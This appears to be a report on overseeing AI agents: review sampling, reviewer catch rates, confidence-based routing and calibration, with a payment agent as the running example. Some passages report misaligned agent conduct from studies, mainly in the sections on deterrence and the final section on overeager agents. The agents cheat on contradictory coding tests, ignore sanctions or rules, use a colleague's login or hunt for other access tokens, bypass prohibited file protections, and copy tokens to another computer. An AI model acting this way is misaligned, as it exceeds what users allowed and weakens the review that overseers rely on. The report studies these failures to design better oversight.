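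Reviewers also check less when they expect fewer errors. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error, although the true figure was 30%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. The reviewer's instructions gave it the cost of a lookup and of a missed error, so checking less was sensible given the error rate it was told. People may also check less after several months without errors, and they already tend to miss rare targets. Random sampling can't prevent either problem because the sample has the same low error rate as the agent's work.

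A company therefore needs to measure s rather than assume it. Mohl and colleagues suggest using about 100 confirmed errors to get a useful estimate of a checker's catch rate. The payment agent takes ten months to make that many, and someone would have to find them all before the company could estimate the rate. Planting errors deliberately produces an estimate much sooner.

Lijo's rule is to stop reviewing altogether after about 3/q clean reviews, where q is the error rate below which review costs more than it saves. For the payment agent, a $3 review that catches 60% of errors and recovers half the money breaks even at an error rate of 0.2%. Because the reviewer misses 40% of errors, the company would need 2,500 clean reviews rather than 1,500, which would take just over two years at 100 a month.

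### Repairing what the reviewer finds

Finding an error after the fact helps most if someone can still repair it, and it would be convenient if the agent could do that. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well agents repair errors in *SecondChance*. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated customer service, office and personal tasks, and had 12 models take over just after each error. Each model faced every error four times: with no help, with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, with the wrong action pointed out, and with a repair plan.

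Most of the models fully recovered from only 2% of the errors, both without help and when told which action was wrong. With a repair plan, the figure rose to 5%. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, went from 16% to 27%. Full recovery was a demanding standard because the agent also had to finish the original task and tell the user, if there was one, about the error. But even with a plan, GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error in only 43% of cases. Some of the errors could not be fixed, which lowers all of these figures. On the customer service and office errors that the researchers had shown were fixable, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered 54% of the time with a plan.

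A reviewer who reports an error to the agent should say how to repair it and then check the result. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that finished successfully left the original error in place, including some duplicate payments. In another set, agents with a repair plan corrected the error in 84 runs but then undid the repair in 13 of them.

Detecting errors quickly mattered less than one might expect. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs step by step to see when a repair stopped being possible. In nine, repair became impossible as soon as the agent took the wrong action, so even an immediate review would have come too late. In 14 others, the error was still repairable at the end of the run. Those 14 are somewhat encouraging for sampling, but the simulations don't include people who spend the money or act on the wrong message in the meantime. The chance of recovering a real payment probably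 falls each day.

### Whether random checks deter an agent

Random checks find people's errors and also make people more careful when no one is checking. A driver who may meet a speed camera slows down even where there is none, and research on deterrence suggests that the likelihood of being caught matters more than the size of the penalty. Most of the evidence so far suggests that AI agents don't react this way, so reviewing a small sample of their work probably won't improve the rest.

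In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. In half of the runs, a notice told the agent that a human auditor would review every file change. The notice had no statistically reliable effect on cheating after correction for multiple comparisons. Two of the models never cheated, so the notice couldn't reduce their cheating. A model added later cheated in 43% of runs with the notice and 95% without it, which suggests that some models may respond. Telling the agents that the specification took priority over the tests worked much better than the notice, and none of the seven models given this instruction cheated in any of 280 runs.

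Mentioning enforcement can even reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier under a regulation that required environmental certification, where certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the researchers added that enforcement was by random audit, detection was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models and rose in none. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%. People sometimes react the same way. In a study of daycare centers, parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Okamoto and colleagues changed the odds of an audit and the fine together, so the result doesn't show what a notice of random review would do without a weak penalty.

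Agents may also ignore punishment. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its instructions told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more of that conflict. By contrast, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits curbed models' attempts to gain rewards without doing useful work. However, most of those models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

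A company should therefore not count on deterrence when deciding how many actions to review, but it should still keep the selection secret. If payments under $500 are never in the sample, an attacker who has manipulated the agent can stay under that amount. An agent that behaves better when it knows someone will check would also make the sample look cleaner than the rest of its work. Software outside the agent's reach can avoid both problems by drawing the sample after the payments have gone out.

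The people responsible for an agent are easier to influence. *Guardrails Between Agents* notes that contracts, liability and regulation still apply to the organizations that run agents. Bodkin and colleagues expect their audits to make staff study AI-written work more carefully, and they cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more. A manager who knows that reviewers will trace wrong payments to the permissions he set has a reason to tighten those permissions.

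## Routing by confidence, and what a useful score must tell

If the payment agent's confidence were lower on its wrong payments, reviewing the 100 lowest-confidence payments each month could include several of the ten errors, while a random sample of 100 would include one on average. This works only if the score separates right actions from wrong ones and the reviewer improves the actions sent to them. The company also has to decide how much confidence is enough for an action to skip review.

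### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's rule (1970) sets out when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyzes a form of the rule in which a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c. The classifier should answer only if its best answer has a probability above 1 − c of being right. If c is 0.2, the cutoff is 80%, so probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a version for errors with unequal losses, in which the classifier declines when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining.

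For an agent, declining means sending the action to a person, who may miss the error, so the rule also needs a catch rate. Let e be the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action runs, c the cost of a review, and s the catch rate. Without a review, the expected cost is eL. With one, it is c + (1 − s)eL. The review is cheaper when

e > c / (sL)

This ignores false alarms, but a company can add their expected cost to c.

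For the payment agent, a review costs $3 and a wrong payment loses $5,000 on average. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the threshold for review is an error probability of 3 / (0.6 × 5,000), or 0.1%. Only payments with at least 99.9% confidence should skip review.

The agent's average payment has a 1% chance of being wrong, ten times the threshold, so reviewing it costs $3 and saves $30 on average. The score therefore has to identify payments that are much safer than average, and stated scores of 90 or 95 are too coarse for that. A payment with a true 95% chance of being right has an error risk 50 times the threshold, and a model that gives scores in steps of five has nothing between 95 and 100.

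The threshold changes with the size of the payment and the quality of the reviewer. The second catch rate in this table comes from Anthropic's coding testers.

| Loss if the payment is wrong | Skip review above (60% catch rate) | Skip review above (13.6% catch rate) |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 87.5% | 45% |
| $500 | 99% | 95.6% |
| $5,000 | 99.9% | 99.56% |
| $35,000 | 99.986% | 99.94% |

A fixed confidence threshold of 0.9, a common default, suits a loss of about $50. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also concludes that no single confidence threshold is best when errors have different consequences. The cost of a review can also vary, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for. If checking a payment against a complicated contract takes half an hour, the review costs $30, and the error probability that justifies a review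 for a $5,000 loss rises from 0.1% to 1%.

The document-recognition paper instead assumes that every reviewed item has the same remaining chance r of being wrong, which could include errors the reviewer introduces. Review is then worthwhile only if confidence is below 1 − r − c/L. With r at 0.4%, the cutoff for a $5,000 loss falls from 99.9% to 99.54%, because a reviewer who leaves one item in 250 wrong can't improve a payment whose chance of being wrong was already lower than that.

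Checking that a score justifies such a high cutoff also takes a long time. By the rule of three, a reviewer who misses nothing would have to check 3,000 payments above the cutoff and find no errors to show that fewer than 0.1% of them are wrong. The agent takes three months to make that many payments in total, including those below the cutoff.

### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration, the match between confidence and results, is expected calibration error (ECE). As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, it groups predictions with similar confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

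ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, n is the total, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of 0 means average confidence equals accuracy in every group.

Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank right predictions above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong prediction are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. Random ranking gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

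The table compares three ways of scoring the same ten actions, of which eight are right and two are wrong.

| | Flat score | Inflated score | Two-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the right actions | 80% for all eight | 95% for all eight | 100% for five, 60% for three |
| Confidence in the wrong actions | 80% for both | 85% for both | 60% for both |
| ECE | 0 points | 21 points | 0 points |
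| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Error rate if the top eight run without review | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Error rate if the top five run without review | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because picking the two actions with the lowest confidence means picking at random. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) makes the same point with a model that gives 30% confidence on every question. The inflated score ranks the actions perfectly, but a company that took its numbers literally and set a threshold of 80% would let both wrong actions run.

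The last two rows are points on a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of actions that run without review, and risk is the error rate among them. With a useful score, risk falls as coverage shrinks. The curve is easier to act on than AUROC because it shows a company how many reviews it would need to reach an acceptable error rate.

A company can repair the inflated score through recalibration, which means checking past actions and replacing each stated number with how often actions with that number turned out right. The usual recalibration methods preserve the order of the scores, so they leave AUROC unchanged and can't help the flat score.

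Real scores can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, had Claude Opus 4.8 read 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and estimate whether the court had found a violation. The model's own estimate had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.16. Saka then put the model's scores for each paragraph through formulas for combining evidence. AUROC hardly changed, at 0.82, but ECE rose to 0.46. The formulas assumed that about 90% of cases end in a violation, as in the training data, but only half of the sample did.

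### How good the ranking has to be

Even with a respectable AUROC, a confidence score can lead a model to withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and has an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical of published results. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. This loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95, higher than any reported method achieves on knowledge-intensive questions.

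The payment agent makes fewer errors, but its threshold is much stricter. The next table assumes that scores for right and wrong payments follow bell curves of equal width, that the company has calibrated the scores perfectly, and that every wrong payment costs the company $5,000.

| AUROC | Wrong payments among the 100 with least confidence | Payments out of 1,000 that can skip review |
|---|---|---|
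| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 88 |
| 0.95 | 8.4 | 560 |

With an AUROC of 0.8, the 100 least confident payments would include almost half of the month's errors, far more than a random sample of the same size. But only 88 payments would be safe enough to skip review. A company with time for 100 reviews can use a fairly good score to choose which payments to check, but the score doesn't show that the other 900 are safe.

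### Where routing has found errors

In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors fall among a model's least confident predictions. They trained models to judge whether news articles were positive, negative or neutral about a named person or organization. They calculated confidence from the models' internal probabilities, averaged over 30 slightly varied predictions, rather than asking the models to state it. In four collections of articles, the error rate in the least confident tenth of predictions was 2.1 to 4.4 times the overall rate. In the collection with the highest ratio, it was 33.6%, compared with 7.6% overall, so that tenth contained about 44% of the errors.

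As the review extended to more confident predictions, it covered fewer errors per prediction. On average across nine overlapping collections and subsets, the least confident tenth held 31% of the errors and the least confident half held 83%. Reviewing only that half would leave 17% of the errors unreviewed, which would be a good result for a company that can tolerate them but a poor one if each error costs $5,000.

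Content moderation is closer to the routing companies use for agents, because uncertain items go to people. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision was right. Its inputs were the language model's internal probabilities and stated confidence, plus two flags the language model could raise, for missing evidence and for an unclear policy. On a set of English texts that GPT-4o mini had judged, the small model reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best simple score. The number of items sent to people fell from 331 to 148.

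Bachar and colleagues estimate that errors and reviews cost $132 with the simple score, $127 with no escalation, and $38 with their method. Their published formula seems to count each avoided error twice, once by leaving out its loss and again by subtracting it, so the figures for ranking and escalations are more reliable than the dollar amounts. The formula also assumes that a person always corrects an error. Results on short videos were mixed, and the method saved little or nothing for several of the nine models.

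In that study, a review cost about 64% as much as an error. At that ratio, even a perfect reviewer should see an item only if it is more likely to be wrong than right, which is a much easier target than 99.9% confidence. The study supports using stated confidence as one input among several, because leaving it out raised estimated costs by roughly 5–15%.

Saka's court cases are an example of routing when the company wants few errors. For the full set of 1,000 cases, Saka used a simple word-frequency model, recalibrated its combined score, and chose separate thresholds for the two possible outcomes. With a target of 95% accuracy, the system decided 14% of cases alone and was right in 96.8% of them. Answering "violation" every time would have been right in 89.8% of all cases. The other 86% of cases went to a person, including 96.3% of the errors the system would have made.

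Sending a random 86% of cases to a person would have covered 86% of the errors, so the last figure is less impressive than it looks. The comparison system, which lacked these adjustments, sent 71% of cases to a person and covered 72% of the errors, hardly better than random selection. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, argues that such systems are valuable because they can document the accuracy of the cases they decide alone. That seems right, but a law firm hoping to save time would still have to read 86% of the cases.

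### Release rules with an error guarantee

Choosing the threshold that looks best on past data is risky, because one of many candidates can look good by luck. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* describes a way to choose one with a statistical guarantee on its error rate. The company sets the highest error rate it will accept among answers released without review, such as 5%, and the highest chance it will accept of choosing a threshold that exceeds this limit, such as 10%. Experts then judge a set of pilot answers that the candidate thresholds would have released.

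For each rule, the test counts the errors among the judged answers the rule would have released, then calculates the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly 5%. With one error in 100 answers, that probability is 3.7%, so the rule would pass at the 10% level if it were the only candidate. With many candidates, the method applies a stricter limit to each, so that the chance of approving even one bad rule stays below 10%. It then selects the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, every answer goes to a person.

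The researchers tested this on questions about financial reports. GPT-5.4 mini answered each question, and a stronger model scored the answer and sent it back with comments, for up to ten rounds. Checked benchmark answers stood in for the experts' judgments. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved a rule in only 3 of 30 trials, and the system released 2.5% of answers on average. With 5,000 evaluations, the system released 24.2%. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

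Simpler rules, which relied only on several high scores in a row to release an answer, did badly. Four of them released 77–87% of answers, but 5.7–8.2% of those were wrong, above the 5% limit. Two others required repeated perfect scores and released at most 1.3% of answers.

The number of evaluations needed for the guarantee grows with the inverse square of the margin between a rule's true error rate and the limit. In simulations, the method needed 600 evaluations when the margin was five percentage points and 16,300 when it was one. On a set of harder financial questions, it approved nothing at the 5% limit even after 800 evaluations, although the best rule's error rate was about 1.5%.

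For the payment agent, the limit would be 0.1% instead of 5%. Even with one candidate rule, the company would need about 2,300 reviewed payments with no errors to pass at the 10% level, or about 3,900 with one error. The guarantee also assumes that the experts judge correctly, that later tasks resemble those in the pilot, and that nobody changes the models. A company that updates its agent every two months might never review enough payments between updates to finish the test.

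An average can also hide a bad result for an uncommon type of case. Saka's method was supposed to exceed its error limit in no more than 5% of random trials. It did so in 1.5% of trials for cases with a violation, but in 46% for the much rarer cases without one, because each trial had too few of those to set a reliable threshold. A company could have the same problem with fraudulent invoices, since it may have seen only a handful.

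### Whether review improves the routed cases

The calculations so far have used one catch rate for every action. But low-confidence actions may be hard for people as well as for the model. If so, the reviewer's catch rate will be lower for errors in those actions than for ordinary errors.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested this using other models as reviewers. In one Slovenian collection, the least confident tenth of predictions included 90 errors out of 216. Replacing all 216 with a second classifier's predictions corrected 24 errors but introduced 59 new ones. A language model that saw the first model's predictions corrected 11 errors and introduced 9. Correcting all 90 errors would have raised the overall score by 9.1 points. The best available option raised it by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

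For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected true and false statements about people's plans for the coming week. A classifier based mainly on word counts told the true statements from the false ones with 69% accuracy. Other participants saw the classifier's score for each statement and could change it freely. Their accuracy was 51%, no better than guessing, because they tended to believe the statements whether or not they were true. When participants could move the score by only ten points, accuracy was 67%.

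Kleinberg and Verschuere also looked separately at the 180 statements on which the classifier was least certain, those it gave a probability of deception between 40% and 60%. Confidence routing would send these statements to a person.

| Who decided | Accuracy on the uncertain statements |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 62% |
| People who could adjust its score by ten points | 59% |
| People who could overrule it | 55% |
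| People without its score | 53% |

The differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people helped. Lie detection is an unusually hard test, since unaided people do little better than a coin flip. Someone reviewing a payment can compare the account number with the supplier's records, and may be able to phone the supplier. The experiment is therefore a reason not to assume that a person improves every uncertain decision, but it is weak evidence of how much an accounts clerk would help.

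If routing raises the share of wrong payments among those reviewers see from 1% to nearly 5%, reviewers should be less inclined to approve everything without scrutiny. The company would have to measure whether this advantage outweighs the greater difficulty of the cases.

### Risk of failure and value of intervening

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the probability of failure is the wrong quantity to route on, even when it is accurate. It describes two points in an agent's work with the same failure risk of 0.82. At one, a more capable helper could take over and finish the task. At the other, the agent has already made success impossible, so the helper would fail too. The best choice is to hand over the first task and abandon the second, but a threshold on the risk score would treat both the same way because their scores are equal.

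Recalibration can't separate them either. It replaces each score with a new one, so two cases that both score 0.82 will get the same new score. If recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, any set of cases you can select with a threshold afterwards is one you could have selected with a threshold before.

The quantity that matters is the difference between two expected results:

value of intervening = expected result if someone intervenes − expected result if the agent continues

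A failure score describes only the second term. That would be enough if intervention worked equally well everywhere, as the threshold c / (sL) assumes by using a single s.

To measure both terms, Zhang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They returned an agent to the same point several times and tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert planning program, or quitting. A success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for handing over and for each step. They then calculated a policy's regret, which is how much worse its choice turned out than the best available one.

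Two predictors used the same information and training method and differed only in what they learned to predict. Predicting whether the agent would fail led to an average regret of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for predicting how much a handover would be worth. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed all along the scale. A standard recalibration of the agents' confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged.

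Zhang and colleagues then ran a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper for two much smaller models.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 24% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |
| Decide by failure risk | 48% | 37% |
| Decide by the predicted value of each option | 35% | 45% |

Deciding by value produced more successes from fewer handovers. The test doesn't separate the effect of better handovers from the effect of quitting hopeless tasks at better times. The gain was also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its own answer, and on one set it could have been chance. The helper was never a person, so the figures aren't direct evidence about human reviewers. The logical point still applies to them, since a person can't rescue every action that is likely to fail.

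Interrupting an agent can also make things worse. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a language model critic corrected agents partway through their tasks. This sometimes rescued a failing run and sometimes disrupted one that would have succeeded. Even under favorable conditions, the gain was only about 1 to 3 percentage points. The paper recommends a small pilot to compare rescues with disruptions before a company turns on such a system.

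Part of the trouble may be that failure predictors learn to recognize hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can do well this way without detecting that a particular run is going wrong. Such a predictor is useful for deciding which model should attempt a task, or whether to attempt it at all, but less useful for deciding when to step in.

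For the payment agent, this means estimating how often a reviewer would catch each kind of error. Take two payments, each with a 1% chance of being wrong and a possible loss of $5,000. In the first, the likely error is a mistyped account number, which a reviewer with the invoice would catch 90% of the time, so a review is worth $45. In the second, the likely problem is a forged invoice that looks genuine. The same reviewer would catch it 5% of the time, so a review is worth $2.50, less than the $3 it costs. If phoning the supplier on a known number cost $10 and exposed 90% of forgeries, the company should call instead.

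Since a company can't replay its payments, it can estimate these catch rates by recording whether each review corrected an error, missed one or stopped a sound payment, and by planting errors of each kind. Forgeries may be too rare for the company to learn much about them from the records alone.

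## When a model's stated confidence is unreliable

Asking a model for a confidence score works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. But in most tests of agents, this self-reported confidence is too high, and in some it is about as high for failures as for successes. Its reliability depends largely on when the model gives the score and what evidence it has by then.

### Judging finished work

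In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files of a real program. A second copy of the same model then read each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct. It could explore the code but couldn't see the test results.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
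|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably complete more of the tasks. If the success rate rose to 75% and the scores stayed the same, most of the overconfidence would disappear, but the scores would be no better at separating good work from bad. All three AUROCs are close to 0.5, the value for a random ranking, so a company that reviewed the lowest-scoring changes would have found few more errors than if it had picked changes at random.

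Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a finished code change looks plausible and draws attention away from the task's difficulty. On a task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, a copy of the model that had seen only the task and the existing code estimated a 45% chance of success, citing uncertainty about the setting's exact name. A copy that saw the finished change estimated 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the change failed. For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made afterwards, though with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

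Telling the second copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. In one case, the ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in a one-line addition to a library catalog. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would drop the new field, and was 25% confident. That change also failed. The calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

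For GPT, however, the instruction lowered the scores of good and bad changes almost equally, by 11 and 12 points. Ordinary recalibration achieved a better ECE, 0.01, without the bug hunt, which more than doubled the cost of each review. For Claude and Gemini, scores fell further for bad changes than for good ones, and AUROC rose to 0.64 and 0.57. The bug hunt may therefore have found real faults in their work, but these gains could also be due to chance.

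### Halfway through a long task

A warning partway through a task would be more useful than one at the end, since a person could intervene before the agent did any damage. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a warning in long research tasks, where an agent searches the web for the answer to an obscure question. Five models stated their confidence at every step. At the halfway point their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. AUROC was about 0.60 then and rose to 0.85 at the final step.

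The early scores were poor partly because agents kept changing direction. One agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches with different keywords, then jumped to 85% when it opened the right man's Wikipedia page. The first few scores were for searches it soon abandoned. In one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one change of direction, and the average run had 8.5.

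Suppose a company routes runs by confidence, flagging every run that scores below 80%. If it used scores from halfway through each run, 68% of the flagged runs would go on to fail, only slightly above the 62% failure rate for all runs. If it used scores from the end, 95% of the flagged runs would have failed. A low final score was therefore a reliable sign of failure, but a high one was weak evidence of success, because 54% of the failed runs had final scores of 80% or more.

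A research agent mostly reads web pages, so waiting for its final confidence score does little harm. A payment agent may send money well before its last step, so the company should probably ask for the score just before the payment call, when the agent has finished looking up the invoice and the supplier. In a smaller test on command-line tasks, where actions change files, the halfway scores were more informative, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Li and colleagues found that agents changed direction less often in these tasks, which may explain the difference.

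Combining the scores from each step doesn't give a reliable score for the whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an agent can be well calibrated at every step and badly calibrated overall, because errors at different steps are related. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence at each of ten steps and is right 95% of the time at each one. Multiplying the step scores gives about a 60% chance that a run contains no errors. That is correct if the errors are independent, but if they all fall in the same 5% of runs, the other 95% contain no errors.

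Lin and colleagues also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found overconfidence at late stages, which averaging across all stages hid. In the research tasks, the overconfidence was worse in the middle. A company therefore has to measure calibration at the step where it will use the confidence score.

### Searching the web and running code

Tools can reduce or increase a model's overconfidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three setups: without tools, with instructions for using a tool, and after training to use it. They compared the model's confidence across the setups on the questions it got wrong in all three.

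| Questions | Tool | Confidence in wrong answers, no tool | After training to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Python code | 97% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Python code | 97% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Python code | 97% | 89% |

Search also raised the model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 19% to 27%, but the model was more confident in the errors that remained. Xuan and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to the tools' outputs. A search returns text that looks like support whether or not it is correct, while a program can fail or return a number that contradicts the answer. Even with code, the model's confidence in its wrong answers was close to 90%.

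An old web page might show the payment agent a supplier's former account number and make the wrong payment look well supported. A short program can determine whether the account number on the invoice matches the one in the supplier's record. The company can then send any mismatch to a person without asking the model how confident it is.

### Documents the agent missed

An agent may also give a confident answer without having found the document that matters. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested one leading model from each of six laboratories on 41 invented finance and insurance questions. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with a full folder that also contained irrelevant ones. The full folder lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points.

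With the full folder, 120 of the 167 wrong answers that came with a confidence score (72%) had a score of 80 or more. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of details such as the date format, and a provisional regrading lowered the share to about 50%. The exact share is uncertain, but both methods found many confident errors.

Some models' scores would be more useful for routing than others. The next table shows, under the original grading, what would happen if a company sent every answer scored below 90 to a person.

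| | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a score | 123 | 118 |
| Wrong answers | 26 | 23 |
| Answers sent to a person | 5 | 37 |
| Wrong answers among those sent | 4 | 14 |
| Error rate among the rest | 19% | 11% |

GPT-5.6-sol almost always gave a score of 90 or more, so the rule would send very few answers to a person and miss 22 of the 26 errors. Fable 5 used more of the scale. Reviewing the 31% of its answers that the rule selects would catch 14 of its 23 errors, about twice as many as reviewing a random 31%. This would help the company decide which answers to check first, but 11% of the unreviewed answers would be wrong, far above the 0.1% error rate at which the company could let an average payment skip review.

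These models are much newer than the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested, and their average confidence was closer to their accuracy. This may be partly because they answered most of the questions correctly. The tasks were also quite different, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether models have become better at recognizing their own errors.

### Deciding when to call a person

Confidence routing assumes that a model will report low confidence when a person should take over. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* with 400 invented clinic cases. The agent could answer, ask a question, decline, or escalate to a person. A single detail could change the right choice. For example, if a routine request for a medication refill didn't include the dose, the agent should ask a question, but if a later message described symptoms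 of an overactive thyroid, it should escalate.

Five small open models, with up to 9.7 billion parameters, missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations, even after they were told that missing one was worse than escalating needlessly. The best model chose correctly in 97% of cases when the information was complete and consistent, but in only 78% when sources conflicted and 69% when a fact was missing. The models' average confidence was between 83% and 95% and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. Confidence predicted wrong decisions with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance.

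The researchers then used a separate set of practice cases to find the best rule based on confidence alone, weighting a missed escalation five times as heavily as a needless one. That rule changed no decisions for any of the five models.

Simple rules that searched the text for contradictions, missing facts and dangerous symptoms did much better when combined with the models' own decisions, reducing missed escalations to between 12% and 24%. Adding the confidence score brought no consistent benefit. But the rules depended on particular phrases, and when Zheng and colleagues reworded 30 of them, the rules recognized none of the new versions. One author also decided the correct action in each case without review by clinicians, so the study is better evidence about the confidence scores than about clinical practice.

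### Likely to succeed but not allowed

All the errors described so far are wrong predictions about whether an answer or action is right. An agent can also be right that an action will succeed but wrong to take it because the user never allowed it, and better calibration can't fix that error.

Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the agent had stated 99% confidence that the command would delete the branches, that score could have been accurate even if the agent had misunderstood the request. Recalibration would not correct for such a misunderstanding, because it compares scores with what happened, and the command would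 have done what the agent predicted.

In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent's access credentials failed partway through a task, and it began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens without asking permission. A token meant for a different task might well have worked, so a high confidence score would again have been reasonable. In a third case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. A good confidence score could have reflected that the agent was guessing, but the job might also have belonged to someone else.

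Anthropic separates overeager behavior from honest mistakes. An agent that deletes a shared database because it takes the database for a test copy has made an honest mistake, and a better estimate of its own accuracy could help. An overeager agent may have all the facts right. Anthropic therefore instructs its automated checker to judge whether the user authorized an action, not just whether the action serves the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Even so, in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent.

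Tests can make an agent look better at respecting limits than it is. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested four coding products in about 7,500 runs on harmless tasks that didn't require going beyond the request. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which reviews this work, Claude Code overreached in 0.0% of runs when the instructions stated what it was authorized to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. Users rarely list everything that is off-limits, so an agent has to infer the limits from context. A company that tests its agent only with carefully written instructions could easily miss the problem.

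Newer models still overreach, though not often in serious ways. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one into a situation that tempted the agent to overreach. In one situation, the agent's own login failed while a colleague's valid login sat in a nearby file. Each of the three models tested used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Across all situations, the models' overreach averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 (least concerning) to 10 (most concerning).

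The averages combine models that behaved differently. Kimi K3 continued to bypass file protections after the project's written instructions prohibited it, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely. Lim and Neo also cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. A confidence threshold would be a poor safeguard against this because the restart may have had a good chance of working.

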